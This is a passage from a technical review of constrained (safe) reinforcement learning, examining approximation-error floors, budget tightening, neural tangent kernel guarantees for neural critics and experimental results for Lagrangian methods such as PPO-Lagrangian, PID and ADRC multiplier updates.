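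But ε_bias also depends on the cap. Let e_r and e_c be the root-mean-square errors in fitting the reward part and the cost part of the advantage. The combined error √ε_bias can be as large as e_r + ξe_c, and multiplying this by 2/ξ gives

2e_r/ξ + 2e_c.

The cost part no longer depends on the margin. Suppose γ = 0.99, e_r = 0 and e_c = 0.05. Reducing ζ from 10 to 1 raises the cap from 20 to 200 and the maximum √ε_bias from 1 to 10. The reward floor also rises from 1 to 10, but the violation floor stays at 0.1. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) uses a similar algorithm inside a larger optimisation problem and makes the same point, describing the factor 2/ξ as a normalisation and not as a way to suppress the approximation floor.

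The apparent conflict with Tian and colleagues, whose floor has ζ in the denominator, therefore comes mostly from how the errors are defined. Their ω measures reward and cost errors separately, before λ multiplies the cost. In both analyses, after the division by the cap, the part of the violation floor that comes from cost errors does not depend on the margin.

The more important difference is how the two results measure error. Limiting the average error over an optimal policy's visits is a milder requirement than limiting the error at the worst state and action. However, nobody knows the optimal policy's visits during training, so an engineer cannot compute ε_bias. Mondal and Aggarwal write that one can assume it is negligible for a rich enough class, such as networks with many parameters, but that is an unmeasured assumption about the network and the task.

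An exactly linear problem does not guarantee a small ε_bias either. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that exploration bonuses and clipping make the critic nonlinear, so the policy may need richer features to follow it. The paper restricts only errors in the *differences* between action values, a weaker condition than limiting the critic's total error, because adding the same amount to every action's value leaves a softmax policy unchanged. The bias of 0.005 in the two-action problem was the same for both actions and so affected only the λ update, while the robot's error was in the difference between the moves and affected only the policy.

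When an algorithm trains a critic, both the critic and the policy class can put a floor under the violation bound. In *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025), the critic's approximation error, ε_app, biases the policy updates, and an incomplete policy class adds an error, ε_bias, that more training cannot remove. *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) extends this type of result to neural critics in the tangent-kernel regime. Its bound on average violation falls as 1/√T over T samples, but only down to √ε_bias + √ε_app. If ε_bias is zero and ε_app is 0.0001, the floor is 0.01, ignoring constants. The 1/√T term reaches 0.01 after 10,000 samples, and from there more data can at most halve the bound.

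| Result | What the error measures | Violation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, as stated | Worst error in the values of any policy | √d·ω/((1 − γ)²ζ) |
| Tian and colleagues, with the division kept | The same | √d·ω/(1 − γ) |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | Mean squared error of policy updates on an optimal policy's visits | (1 − γ)·ζ·√ε_bias |
| *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo* | Policy update error and critic error | √ε_bias + √ε_app |

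### Tightening the budget

An engineer who expects the critic to underestimate the cost can give the algorithm a budget of b − Δ instead of b. In the two-action problem, Δ = 0.005 cancels the bias exactly. The learner brings its estimated cost to 0.495, which corresponds to a true cost of 0.5, and earns the optimal reward of 0.5.

That works so well only because the size and direction of the bias are known. The same Δ lowers the reward to 0.25 if the critic is accurate, and to zero if its estimate is 0.005 too high. Each 0.005 of unnecessary caution lowers the reward by 0.25 because λ⋆ is 50.

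Tightening the budget sacrifices less reward when it offsets sampling error than when it offsets misspecification. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* bounds the violation over K episodes by the sum of an estimation error, an optimisation error and K times the change in the budget, so tightening by Δ subtracts KΔ from the bound. Estimation error grows only as √K, so both Δ and the reward lost per episode can shrink towards zero in longer runs. Misspecification adds an amount proportional to K, so Δ has to stay above a fixed floor however long the run, and the total reward lost also grows in proportion to K.

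Tian and colleagues use tightening to obtain strict feasibility. Their choice of Δ has to meet three requirements:

- It must exceed the total error in the cost, including the misspecification floor.
- It must be less than ζ/2, so that the tightened problem keeps at least half the original margin. The cap on λ doubles to 4/(ζ(1 − γ)) to allow for the smaller margin.
- It must not cost too much reward. The loss is at most 4Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)), so they set Δ = ε(1 − γ)ζ/8, which limits the loss to ε/2.

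These requirements are compatible only if the function class is accurate enough. The theorem asks for

ω ≤ εζ²(1 − γ)³/(1 + √d̃).

With ε = 1 and the other numbers as before, ω must be below about 0.000009, on a scale where values go up to 100. This limit is barely larger than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 100, which is about 0.000008. The version in the paper's appendix, which includes the constants, is stricter. There Δ is 0.0125 and ω must be below about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which a critic that outputs 32-bit numbers cannot achieve in general.

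The number of simulator queries also rises, from order d²/(ε³ζ³(1 − γ)¹¹) for relaxed feasibility to order d²/(ε³ζ⁶(1 − γ)¹⁴). In the example, it rises from 10²³ to 10²⁶. As with the floor, these conditions are sufficient for the proof, and a learner may stay within its budget without meeting them.

Much of the strictness comes from also limiting the loss of reward. An engineer who cares only about safety could raise Δ to just under ζ/2 = 5. If the proof's division by U − λ⋆ is kept, the misspecification floor is then about 11,300ω, so an ω of up to roughly 0.0004 would be tolerable. The reward guarantee would be vacuous, because the bound on the loss is 200 and no policy earns more than 100.

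No value of Δ is certain to work once the critic's error exceeds the margin ζ, which is 0.01 in the two-action problem. Suppose the critic is off by 0.015 and ranks the actions in the wrong order, with an estimated cost of 0.505 for the safe action and 0.495 for the risky one. With the original budget, the risky action appears to satisfy the constraint and earns more reward, so the learner always takes it, at a true cost of 0.51. With a budget of 0.485, both actions appear to be over the limit, and λ rises to its cap. But a higher λ strengthens the preference for the action with the lower estimated cost, which is the risky one.

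## Guarantees proved for neural networks

A few theorems apply directly to neural networks. Duality results bound how much a learner loses by choosing only among policies that a network can represent. Convergence results cover the training of neural critics, but only for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values.

### Duality with network policies

A robot that cannot randomise faces a gap of 2 deliveries between the dual value and the best it can do within budget. Paternain and colleagues bounded the loss from restricting the policies to those of a network. They call a network class *ε-universal* if, for every policy π, some setting of the weights gives a policy π_θ with

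Σₐ |π(a | x) − π_θ(a | x)| ≤ ε in every state x.

Suppose rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 per step, with discount factor γ. Small differences in each decision compound, so after t steps the probabilities of all state-action pairs differ by at most (t + 1)ε in total. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up the steps shows that imitating π changes its total reward and its total cost by at most

e = ε/(1 − γ)².

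Now take the best policy for a budget of b − e. The network's imitation of it costs at most b, so it meets the original budget. The imitation loses up to e in reward, and tightening the budget loses up to λₑ·e, where λₑ is the optimal multiplier of the tightened problem. If D_θ is the dual value for network policies, then

R(π⋆) ≥ D_θ ≥ R(π⋆) − (1 + λₑ)·e.

The upper bound holds because maximising the Lagrangian over fewer policies cannot raise it.

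The paper's theorem has ε/(1 − γ) where this argument gives ε/(1 − γ)². The printed bound is correct for totals multiplied by 1 − γ, but not for the totals the paper defines. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 per step until it enters a lift and gets stuck, and the network's softmax always leaves a 0.0005 chance of entering the lift. Then ε = 0.001. With γ = 0.99, a policy that avoids the lift gets a total of 100 and the best network gets about 95.3, a loss of about 4.7. When no constraint binds, the printed bound allows a loss of only 0.1, while the corrected one allows 10.

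A large multiplier magnifies the loss. With λₑ = 50, as in the two-action problem, the bound is 510,000ε, so ε must be below about 0.000002 to guarantee a loss of at most 1.

No continuous network meets the literal definition with a small ε. If a policy turns left on one side of a line and right on the other, a continuous softmax network differs from it by at least 1 somewhere near the line. However, for the argument to hold, the network only has to imitate one policy, on average over the states that policy visits. Even this can fail, because most networks in the literature output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge. A bell curve over steering angles, for example, cannot split its probability evenly between the lobby and the corridor.

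The theorem therefore shows that the dual problem is nearly the right one to solve if the network is flexible enough, but it does not show that training solves it. Paternain and colleagues prove that the dual value converges to near the optimum, assuming that the training algorithm gets within δ of the highest Lagrangian score at every λ. Even a correct dual value does not determine the policy, because the robot's lobby and corridor routes have the same Lagrangian score at λ = 2.

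Their experiment used a small grid world in which an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm maximised the Lagrangian exactly, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per update of λ, the gap shrank more slowly. Grouping cells to make the policy coarser widened the gap, and with very coarse groups the agent failed to learn the task. The policy was a table, so the experiment did not test a neural network.

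*Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2024) states that strong duality does not hold for general parameterised policies. Later theorems avoid this problem by comparing the learner with the best of all policies and including a term for the network's approximation error.

### How a wide network becomes a linear model

Proofs about neural critics mostly rely on the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The simplest case is a critic with one hidden layer of m units,

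f(x; W) = (1/√m)·Σᵣ bᵣσ(Wᵣ·x),

where x is a list of numbers that describes the state and action, with length at most 1, and σ is the activation function. The argument has four steps.

1. Draw the hidden weights Wᵣ⁰ at random and set each output weight bᵣ to +1 or −1 at random. Training never changes the output weights.
2. Replace the network by its linear approximation at the initial weights:
f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W⁰) + Σᵣ (Wᵣ − Wᵣ⁰)·[bᵣσ′(Wᵣ⁰·x)x/√m].
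The bracket depends only on the input and the random draw, so it is a fixed list of features. The critic is linear in these features, with the weight changes Wᵣ − Wᵣ⁰ as coefficients.
3. After every training step, project the weights onto a ball of radius R around W⁰, which means moving them to the nearest point in the ball if they have left it.
4. Apply the analysis of linear critics, and add the approximation error from step 2 to the bound.

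The linear approximation is more accurate in wider networks. If the slope and curvature of σ are at most 1, weights inside the ball can change the output by up to R, while the approximation is off by at most R²/(2√m). In a wide network, small changes in many units can add up to a large change in the output, but each unit changes too little for its curvature to matter. With R = 10, the error bound is 0.5 for 10,000 units and 4.4 for 128 units.

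The same property prevents the critic from learning features. A network trained in the ordinary way might develop a unit that responds to crowds at corners, but a critic in the NTK regime can only reweight the features set by its random initialization.

### CRPO

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) proves an early guarantee for constrained learning with neural networks. Its algorithm has no multiplier. In each round, the algorithm trains critics for reward and cost and estimates the current policy's cost. If the estimate is at most b + η, where η is a tolerance, it changes the policy to raise the reward. Otherwise it changes the policy to lower the cost. At the end, it picks a policy at random from the rounds in which the estimate met this condition.

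The policy and the critics are ReLU networks with one hidden layer. After T rounds, the theorem bounds the expected loss of reward and the expected violation by terms of order

1/((1 − γ)√T) + 1/((1 − γ)^2.5·m^(1/8)),

with a logarithmic factor on the second. The exponent is so small because the bound on the critic's mean squared error falls only as m^(−1/4), and the theorem uses its square root. With γ = 0.99 and returns of at most 100, the second term is uninformative until m exceeds 10²⁴, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes realizability in a new form, since the true values of every policy must belong to a class of infinitely wide networks. A further condition stops the robot's visits from crowding around the kinks of the ReLU units, where the linear approximation fails.

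The violation bound appears to lack a factor of m, the network's width. The algorithm accepts policies that exceed the budget by up to η, and the theorem's value for η includes m/((1 − γ)√T). With this factor, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to m². Mondal and Aggarwal put CRPO's sample complexity for general policies at order 1/((1 − γ)¹³ε⁶), which is 10²⁶ for γ = 0.99 and an error of ε = 1.

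Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, with more than one constraint in each. The policies had two hidden layers of 128 units. On average over ten runs, CRPO kept the costs close to their limits and met the limits sooner than a tuned primal-dual method. At a width of m = 128, m^(−1/8) is 0.55, which is too large for the theorem to explain this result.

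### Neural critics for long-run averages

The newest theorems concern a robot that operates indefinitely. R(π) and C(π) are now the long-run average reward and cost per step, and b is the budget per step. If a day has 100 steps, a limit of 2 collisions a day becomes b = 0.02.

Satheesh, Barman and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic*, analysed a primal-dual method with critics of several layers. After T steps, the average loss of reward and the average violation are both at most of order

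T^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4) + √ε_bias + √ε_app.

Here ε_bias is the policy-class error from the analysis of misspecification, and ε_app bounds the mean squared distance between a policy's true values and the nearest linearised critic in the ball, over the states and actions that the policy visits. The bound must hold for the reward and cost values of every policy in the class. Satheesh and colleagues call this condition analogous to realizability.

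For linear critics, *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* had already proved a rate of T^(−1/2) when the learner knows the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps before the robot's starting point stops mattering. The neural result is slower because the algorithm divides its T steps into √T rounds, each with about √T steps for training the critics. The critic's typical error therefore falls only as T^(−1/4), and the projection makes it hard to show that the critic's bias is much smaller than that.

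The proof sketch also uses strong convexity (the critic's loss curves upwards in every direction), which the paper does not list among its assumptions. If the critic has more weights than there are state-action pairs, the linearised loss is flat in some directions.

### The strongest theorem and its conditions

In *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*, Naskar and Aggarwal improved the rate to T^(−1/2). Their algorithm runs K rounds, with K proportional to T, and uses about T steps in total, up to logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − 2p − 4Le^(−cm) over the critics' random initial weights, both

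(1/K)·Σₖ E[R(π⋆) − R(πₖ)] and (1/K)·Σₖ E[C(πₖ) − b]

are at most of order

log(1/p)/√T + √ε_bias + √ε_app,

where L is the number of layers and c is a constant. The bound leaves out logarithms of T and constants that include the mixing time. It needs all of the following:

- The problem has finitely many states and actions and is *ergodic*. Under every policy, the robot can get from any state to any other, and it does not move in a fixed cycle.
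- Some policy in the network class stays under the budget by ζ, and the algorithm uses ζ to cap λ at 2/ζ.
- The critic's activation function is smooth. Sigmoid and GELU qualify, but ReLU does not.
- The critic's output weights keep their random initial values.
- The algorithm projects the critic's weights onto a ball of radius proportional to log T after every step.
- The critic's width is proportional to T.
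- The gradient of each action's log-probability with respect to the policy's weights has limited size and changes gradually.
- The policy satisfies Fisher non-degeneracy, so every small change to its weights noticeably changes its behaviour.
- The limits ε_bias and ε_app hold for every policy in the class, and ε_bias for every λ up to the cap.

Ergodicity excludes permanent damage, because a robot broken for good by a fall down the stairs can never get back from the broken state to the others. Satheesh and Aggarwal point out that ergodicity also fails when there are transient states, which the robot leaves and never re-enters. Their *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs with General Parameterization* (2026) proves results under a weaker condition that permits such states.

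Even policy networks with smooth activations can violate Fisher non-degeneracy. When a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the policy. The theorem therefore covers a neural critic, but covers a neural policy only if the policy satisfies conditions that standard networks violate for some weights.

The faster rate comes from randomising how long the critic trains. With T = 1,000,000 and the unspecified constants set to 1, every round trains a base critic for 56 steps. Training continues to 112 steps with probability 1/2, to 224 steps with probability 1/4, and so on up to 917,504 steps. After a run of 56·2ʲ steps, the algorithm subtracts the critic's output at the halfway point from its output at the end, multiplies the difference by 2ʲ, and adds it to the base critic's output. Because a run of that length has probability 1/2ʲ, the sum equals, in expectation,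 the output of a critic trained for 917,504 steps. The average run lasts only about 784 steps.

The critic can still be very inaccurate in any single round, because the proof allows a mean squared error of order 1. Small policy steps average this noise out over many rounds. The guarantee therefore applies to the average over rounds, in which safe rounds can offset unsafe ones, and does not cover the last policy.

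### Width and other conditions in practice

The three results differ most in how fast their bounds improve with the width m. The table below ignores constants, logarithms and factors of 1/(1 − γ). T is the number of rounds for CRPO and the number of steps for the other two. Naskar and Aggarwal set m in proportion to T, and the m^(−1/2) in the table follows from their critic bounds if the longest training run is m steps.

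| Result | Learning term | Width term | Width term at 128 units | Width for a term of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | T^(−1/2) | m^(−1/8) | 0.55 | 10¹⁶ |
| Satheesh and colleagues | T^(−1/4) | m^(−1/4) | 0.30 | 10⁸ |
| Naskar and Aggarwal | T^(−1/2) | m^(−1/2) | 0.09 | 10⁴ |

A term of 0.09 per step adds up to 9 collisions in a 100-step day. If the network's width equals T, the number of steps, a million-step run requires a million units per layer. Two such layers have 10¹² weights between them, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Naskar and Aggarwal note that their estimates of what training requires include only steps in the environment, not the network's computation and memory.

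| Feature | Naskar and Aggarwal's theorem | Common practice in deep safe reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Proportional to the number of steps | Fixed, for example 128 units per layer in the CRPO experiments |
| Feature learning | Almost none | All layers learn |
| Data | New runs of the current policy | New batches in PPO-Lagrangian, a replay buffer of old data in off-policy methods |
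| Optimiser | Plain gradient steps, using the critic's gradient at its initial weights | Usually Adam, using the gradient at the current weights |
| Activation | Smooth | ReLU or tanh |
| Projection | After every critic step | Usually none |

The activation function matters least, because tanh is smooth and CRPO's theorem covers ReLU under its own conditions. The source of the data matters more, because none of these theorems assumes Bellman completeness. In the earlier example with places A and B, the critic diverged because half of the data came from A. A robot that follows its policy is almost always at B. If 99% of the data come from B, each round of fitting multiplies the critic's weight by about 0.992, and the critic converges to the correct value of zero. A replay buffer also contains data from older policies, so a critic trained on it lacks this protection.

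### Random features in place of known ones

Under these theorems, the designer has to supply only a description of the state and action, not features in which the true values are linear. The random initial network turns that description into a very long list of features. The theorems still assume that some combination of those features fits the true cost, and any failure of this assumption appears in the bound as √ε_app. Neither Satheesh and colleagues nor Naskar and Aggarwal estimate ε_app for any task.

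The error terms are expected to be small for large networks. Satheesh and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that ε_bias is negligible for the policy networks common in deep reinforcement learning. For neural critics in unconstrained problems where the agent sees only part of the state, *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a poorly fitting linear model leaves a persistent error, whereas a network can approximate broad classes of functions as closely as desired if it is wide and deep enough.

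That approximation result lets the weights take any values. The critics in these theorems, including Huang and colleagues' own, must stay in a ball around their initial weights, and a wider network does not remove this limit. With one hidden layer and an activation whose slope and curvature are at most 1, the linearised critic's slope in any one input is at most about 2R, however wide the network is. (The random initial network adds a small slope of its own.)

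This limit matters at the edge of a hazard zone. Suppose the true cost value jumps by 1 halfway along a corridor, the robot is equally likely to be anywhere in it, and the input scales the corridor to length 1. The best critic of slope s replaces the jump with a ramp and has a mean squared error of 1/(12s). With T = 1,000,000 and R = log T, R is about 14 and s about 28, so √ε_app is at least about 0.055, while the learning term 1/√T is 0.001. At 100 steps a day, 0.055 per step amounts to 5.5 collisions a day, and the budget is 2. Halving √ε_app requires a radius four times as large, which takes 10²⁴ steps when R = log T.

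A designer could choose a larger constant in front of log T, but the bound on the linearisation error grows as R²/√m, where R is the radius and m is the network's width. Keeping the bound the same after doubling the radius requires sixteen times the width.

Ordinary training avoids the restriction by leaving the NTK regime. Over millions of Adam steps, a 128-unit critic can move far from its initial weights and sharpen a ramp by enlarging the weights of a few units. It may therefore fit the cost much better than ε_app implies, but the theorems no longer cover it because its features change during training.

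An engineer can check how far a trained critic has departed from its linear approximation at the initial weights by applying the total weight change to that approximation and comparing its predictions with the network's on new states. If they differ by more than the cost error the engineer can tolerate, the NTK analysis does not describe that critic. If they agree, the engineer can estimate ε_app for that one policy by fitting a linear model on the same random features to measured full returns, then subtracting the noise in the returns from the model's error on new episodes.

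## How Lagrangian deep safe reinforcement learning behaves in experiments

In experiments with neural networks, automatic updates of λ often bring the average cost close to its limit by the end of training. Before then, the cost often exceeds the limit, and repeated runs of the same algorithm can end with very different results. Most published experiments measure these failures without isolating their causes.

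### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO-Lagrangian with OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. With the settings in the paper's revised version, each round of training has four parts.

1. The current policy acts for 20,000 steps.
2. For every action, the algorithm estimates the advantages A_r and A_c, the extra reward and cost compared with the policy's average choice. Each estimate blends observed values, over 20 steps on average, with a critic network's prediction for the steps after that.
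3. The policy network takes gradient steps that favour actions with a high combined advantage, (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ). PPO clips these steps, so the training objective stops rewarding a change once an action has become 20% more or less likely than before. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large λ from causing oversized steps.
4. The multiplier becomes max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − b)), where Ĉ is the average cost of the episodes just collected and η is a step size.

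Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm computes Ĉ by subtracting an exploration bonus from a critic's estimate, whereas PPO-Lagrangian measures it. An error in PPO-Lagrangian's cost critic can therefore push the policy in the wrong direction, but it does not enter the λ update directly.

The critics discount future costs by a factor of 0.99 per step, so the policy update gives little weight to costs several hundred steps ahead. The limit, however, appears to apply to the undiscounted total, in which those costs count fully. Spoor and colleagues report costs of several hundred per episode, and a discounted total could not exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1.

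The *Lagrangian Methods* page of OmniSafe's documentation gives the same update for the multiplier λ in PPO and TRPO, which both collect new data in every round. The library also has Lagrangian versions of DDPG, TD3 and SAC, which are off-policy methods that reuse old data. Some newer off-policy methods update λ from a critic's estimate because they need a separate multiplier for every state.

### What the early benchmarks found

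Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the Safety Gym benchmark in 2019. According to Spoor and colleagues, the Safety Gym paper found simple Lagrangian methods competitive with other safe algorithms but did not analyse the role of λ. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest family it tested, ahead of methods based on constrained policy optimization.

The average episode cost can stay within the safety limit even when some episodes exceed it. *Saute RL* (2022) reports episode costs during training on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal.

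| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

PID-Lagrangian, which changes the λ update, had a lower mean cost than TRPO-Lagrangian but a higher 99th percentile. This can happen because a constraint on expected cost limits only the mean. Sauté, the method the paper proposes, adds safety information to the state and aims to satisfy the constraint in almost every episode.

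### How much depends on λ

In their revised study, Spoor and colleagues used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used benchmark suite. In four, a simple robot moves around a plane and must avoid certain areas or objects. In the other four, a simulated body runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. They trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, then found the value at which the average cost crossed the limit. They ran every setting with ten random seeds, for 35 million steps per run, and the whole study took 2,480 runs.

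| Task | Best fixed λ at a limit of 25 | Best fixed λ at the other limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

Duality theory predicts the direction of these changes. Lowering the limit reduces the Slater margin by the same amount, and the optimal multiplier cannot fall. The theory does not predict their size, which ranges from an increase of a third on Circle to an increase by a factor of about 16 on Hopper.

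These values of λ cannot be compared directly with the theoretical cap of 2H/ζ, however, because the implementation rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. As a result, λ = 1 always balances the two. If the reward gradient is ten times as long as the cost gradient, λ = 2.31 corresponds to a multiplier of 23.1 in the theorems. That multiplier changes with the ratio of the gradients' lengths, even when λ is fixed.

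Choosing λ in advance was unreliable. On the four running tasks with a limit of 25, new runs at the best fixed λ had average costs between 0.5 and 6.3. The two automatic updates in the study, the ordinary rule and PID control, had average costs between 16.8 and 29.8, much closer to the limit but sometimes above it. On the Goal task with the same limit, none of the three methods met the limit on average.

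In the original version of the study, which covered the four navigation tasks, the ordinary update matched the best fixed λ on Circle and Goal and outperformed it on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to different training paths. The path could not matter with a best-response oracle, so the result suggests that gradient training at a fixed λ does not reach the best response.

The fixed-λ runs on Hopper suggest the same thing. If training exactly maximised reward minus λ times cost, the curve of return against cost would be concave, meaning that each further unit of permitted cost would add no more return than the one before. This holds for any class of policies, including a restricted class of networks. On Hopper, the measured curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Imperfect optimisation would explain that shape, but so might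 the smoothing of the curves, variation between seeds, or the gap between discounted training and undiscounted evaluation. The study does not separate these explanations.

### Oscillation and overshoot

The ordinary λ update adds up every past excess of the cost over its limit, which control engineers call *integral control*. It reacts late because λ keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. The paper reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time.

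The delivery robot example shows why a proportional term can help. Under the ordinary update, the robot's probability of taking the lobby circled between 0.25 and 0.75. If λ is instead the running sum plus 2 times the latest overspend, the probability still rises to 0.75 in round 1, but λ rises to 3 instead of 2. That brings the probability back to 0.5 in round 2, where the overspend is zero and λ is 2. The probability and λ then stay at those values.

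The gain of 2 happens to suit this problem. With a gain of 6, λ jumps to 5 in round 1, and the robot never takes the lobby in round 2. Its probability of taking the lobby eventually cycles through 0.5, 1 and 0, a wider swing than with no proportional term.

Later experiments with PID control gave mixed results. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian even after considerable tuning. Spoor and colleagues found that PID control could reduce oscillation but did not consistently outperform the ordinary update. In the revised study, they tested only one configuration, with the derivative term switched off.

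Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), in which the controller also estimates disturbances. The controller models the acceleration of the policy's cost as depending on λ and on an unknown disturbance, which represents noise and changes in the policy. It estimates the disturbance from recent costs and adjusts λ to cancel it.

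The controller also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit. If the cost is initially 60 and not changing, the limit is 25 and the target's speed setting is 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 units of time and about 26 after 50. Starting at the current cost avoids a large initial gap between cost and target, which would drive λ too high.

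The experiments combine three λ updates with four policy-training methods. The table gives the share of training in which the cost was above its limit.

| Policy training | Task | Ordinary λ update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO | RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO | RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
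| DDPG | RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3 | RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

With PPO on RacecarGoal, the average cost during training was 54 with the ordinary update and 30 with ADRC. ADRC can also make the trained policies safer. On a swimming task, PPO policies trained with ADRC violated the limit 14% of the time, compared with 28% for those trained with PID, and earned slightly less reward.

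Each comparison changes the λ controller but keeps the same policy-training method, so the controller evidently causes part of the violation. That part is not evidence that realizability or Bellman completeness fails, because the robot's policy circled even with exact values. The relevant gap in the theory is that most theorems cover only the average over training.

The evidence that delay specifically causes the oscillation is weaker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that ADRC reacts with less lag than integral control, but their proof assumes that one unit of λ always has the same effect on the cost's acceleration, which isn't true for a neural policy. A more direct test would be to update λ using costs from several rounds earlier and measure how much the oscillation grows.

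The ablation trains PPO on RacecarGoal with parts of the controller removed. The violation rate was 33% for the full method, 65% without the gradual target and 54% without the adaptive observer setting. These figures have no reported spread. In the main comparison, the full method averaged 47% on the same task with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so differences between runs could account for much of the effect.

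ADRC also needs tuning. Raising one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20% to 70%. Even the worst setting had a lower violation rate than PID's 79%, but the spread across ADRC settings is larger than the average difference between ADRC and PID.

On RacecarGoal, changing the controller that sets λ helped TRPO considerably but left the average cost of DDPG and TD3 at about 40, which suggests that these off-policy methods have another problem there. Biased critics are one possible cause. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) attributes value-estimation bias to SAC-Lagrangian and to off-policy methods in general. Critics trained on old data also depend more on completeness. But the experiments do not measure critic error, and poor exploration or too little training could have the same effect.

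### A multiplier for every state

A single λ puts the same price on cost everywhere. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, instead require safety from every starting state and train a network that outputs a multiplier λ(x) for each state x. They attribute the oscillation of earlier multiplier networks to three causes:

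- The multiplier lags behind the policy, as a single λ does.
- A network generalises, so raising the penalty at a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby.
- When the policy stops visiting a hazard, the network can forget the penalty there.

Their method, SAC-ALaM, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which acts on the policy at once and does not wait for λ(x) to rise. It then trains the multiplier network by regression towards the target

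max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

where F(x) is the expected future cost from x and ρ is the strength of the penalty. The paper reports that SAC-ALaM is safer and earns more than its baselines, with steadier training. That supports the remedy, but it does not establish which of the three causes mattered, because the squared penalty also changes the policy update directly.

SAC-ALaM estimates F(x) with a cost critic, since nobody can measure the expected cost from every state. Critic error therefore affects both the multiplier and the policy step. To guard against underestimation, the algorithm trains two cost critics and uses the higher estimate.

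Under this choice, no policy has a positive Slater margin. The constraint is F(x) ≤ 0 and costs are never negative, so the best possible policy has F(x) = 0. With exact values, the target for λ(x) can never fall, so the multiplier can fall only through errors in the networks, such as a negative cost estimate or imperfect regression. If the critic wrongly predicts 0.02 at a perfectly safe state and ρ is 10, the target rises by 0.2 at every update.

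The convergence proof assumes that function approximation is exact and that the policy is optimised exactly at each update. It also assumes that reward is concave and F convex in the policy, which is not generally true in CMDPs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual workaround, working with visit frequencies, is hard to extend to constraints at every state.

### Choosing a cap in practice

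Theorists set the cap on λ at 2H/ζ so that λ can rise high enough to enforce the constraint, while practitioners mostly worry about λ rising too high. In the experiments by Spoor and colleagues, the ordinary update puts no upper limit on λ, and the PID version caps it at 100. The plotted averages of λ stay far below 100, so the cap probably had little effect.

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) chose their caps from a sweep. They trained a transformer to adapt to a new task from its history of states, actions, rewards and costs, without changing its weights. At deployment, their method multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λĉ), where λ is the multiplier and ĉ is the predicted cost of the next step, and then rescales the probabilities. This makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. After each episode,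 λ rises or falls according to the measured cost. PPO-Lagrangian training uses λ differently, but its update has the same form.

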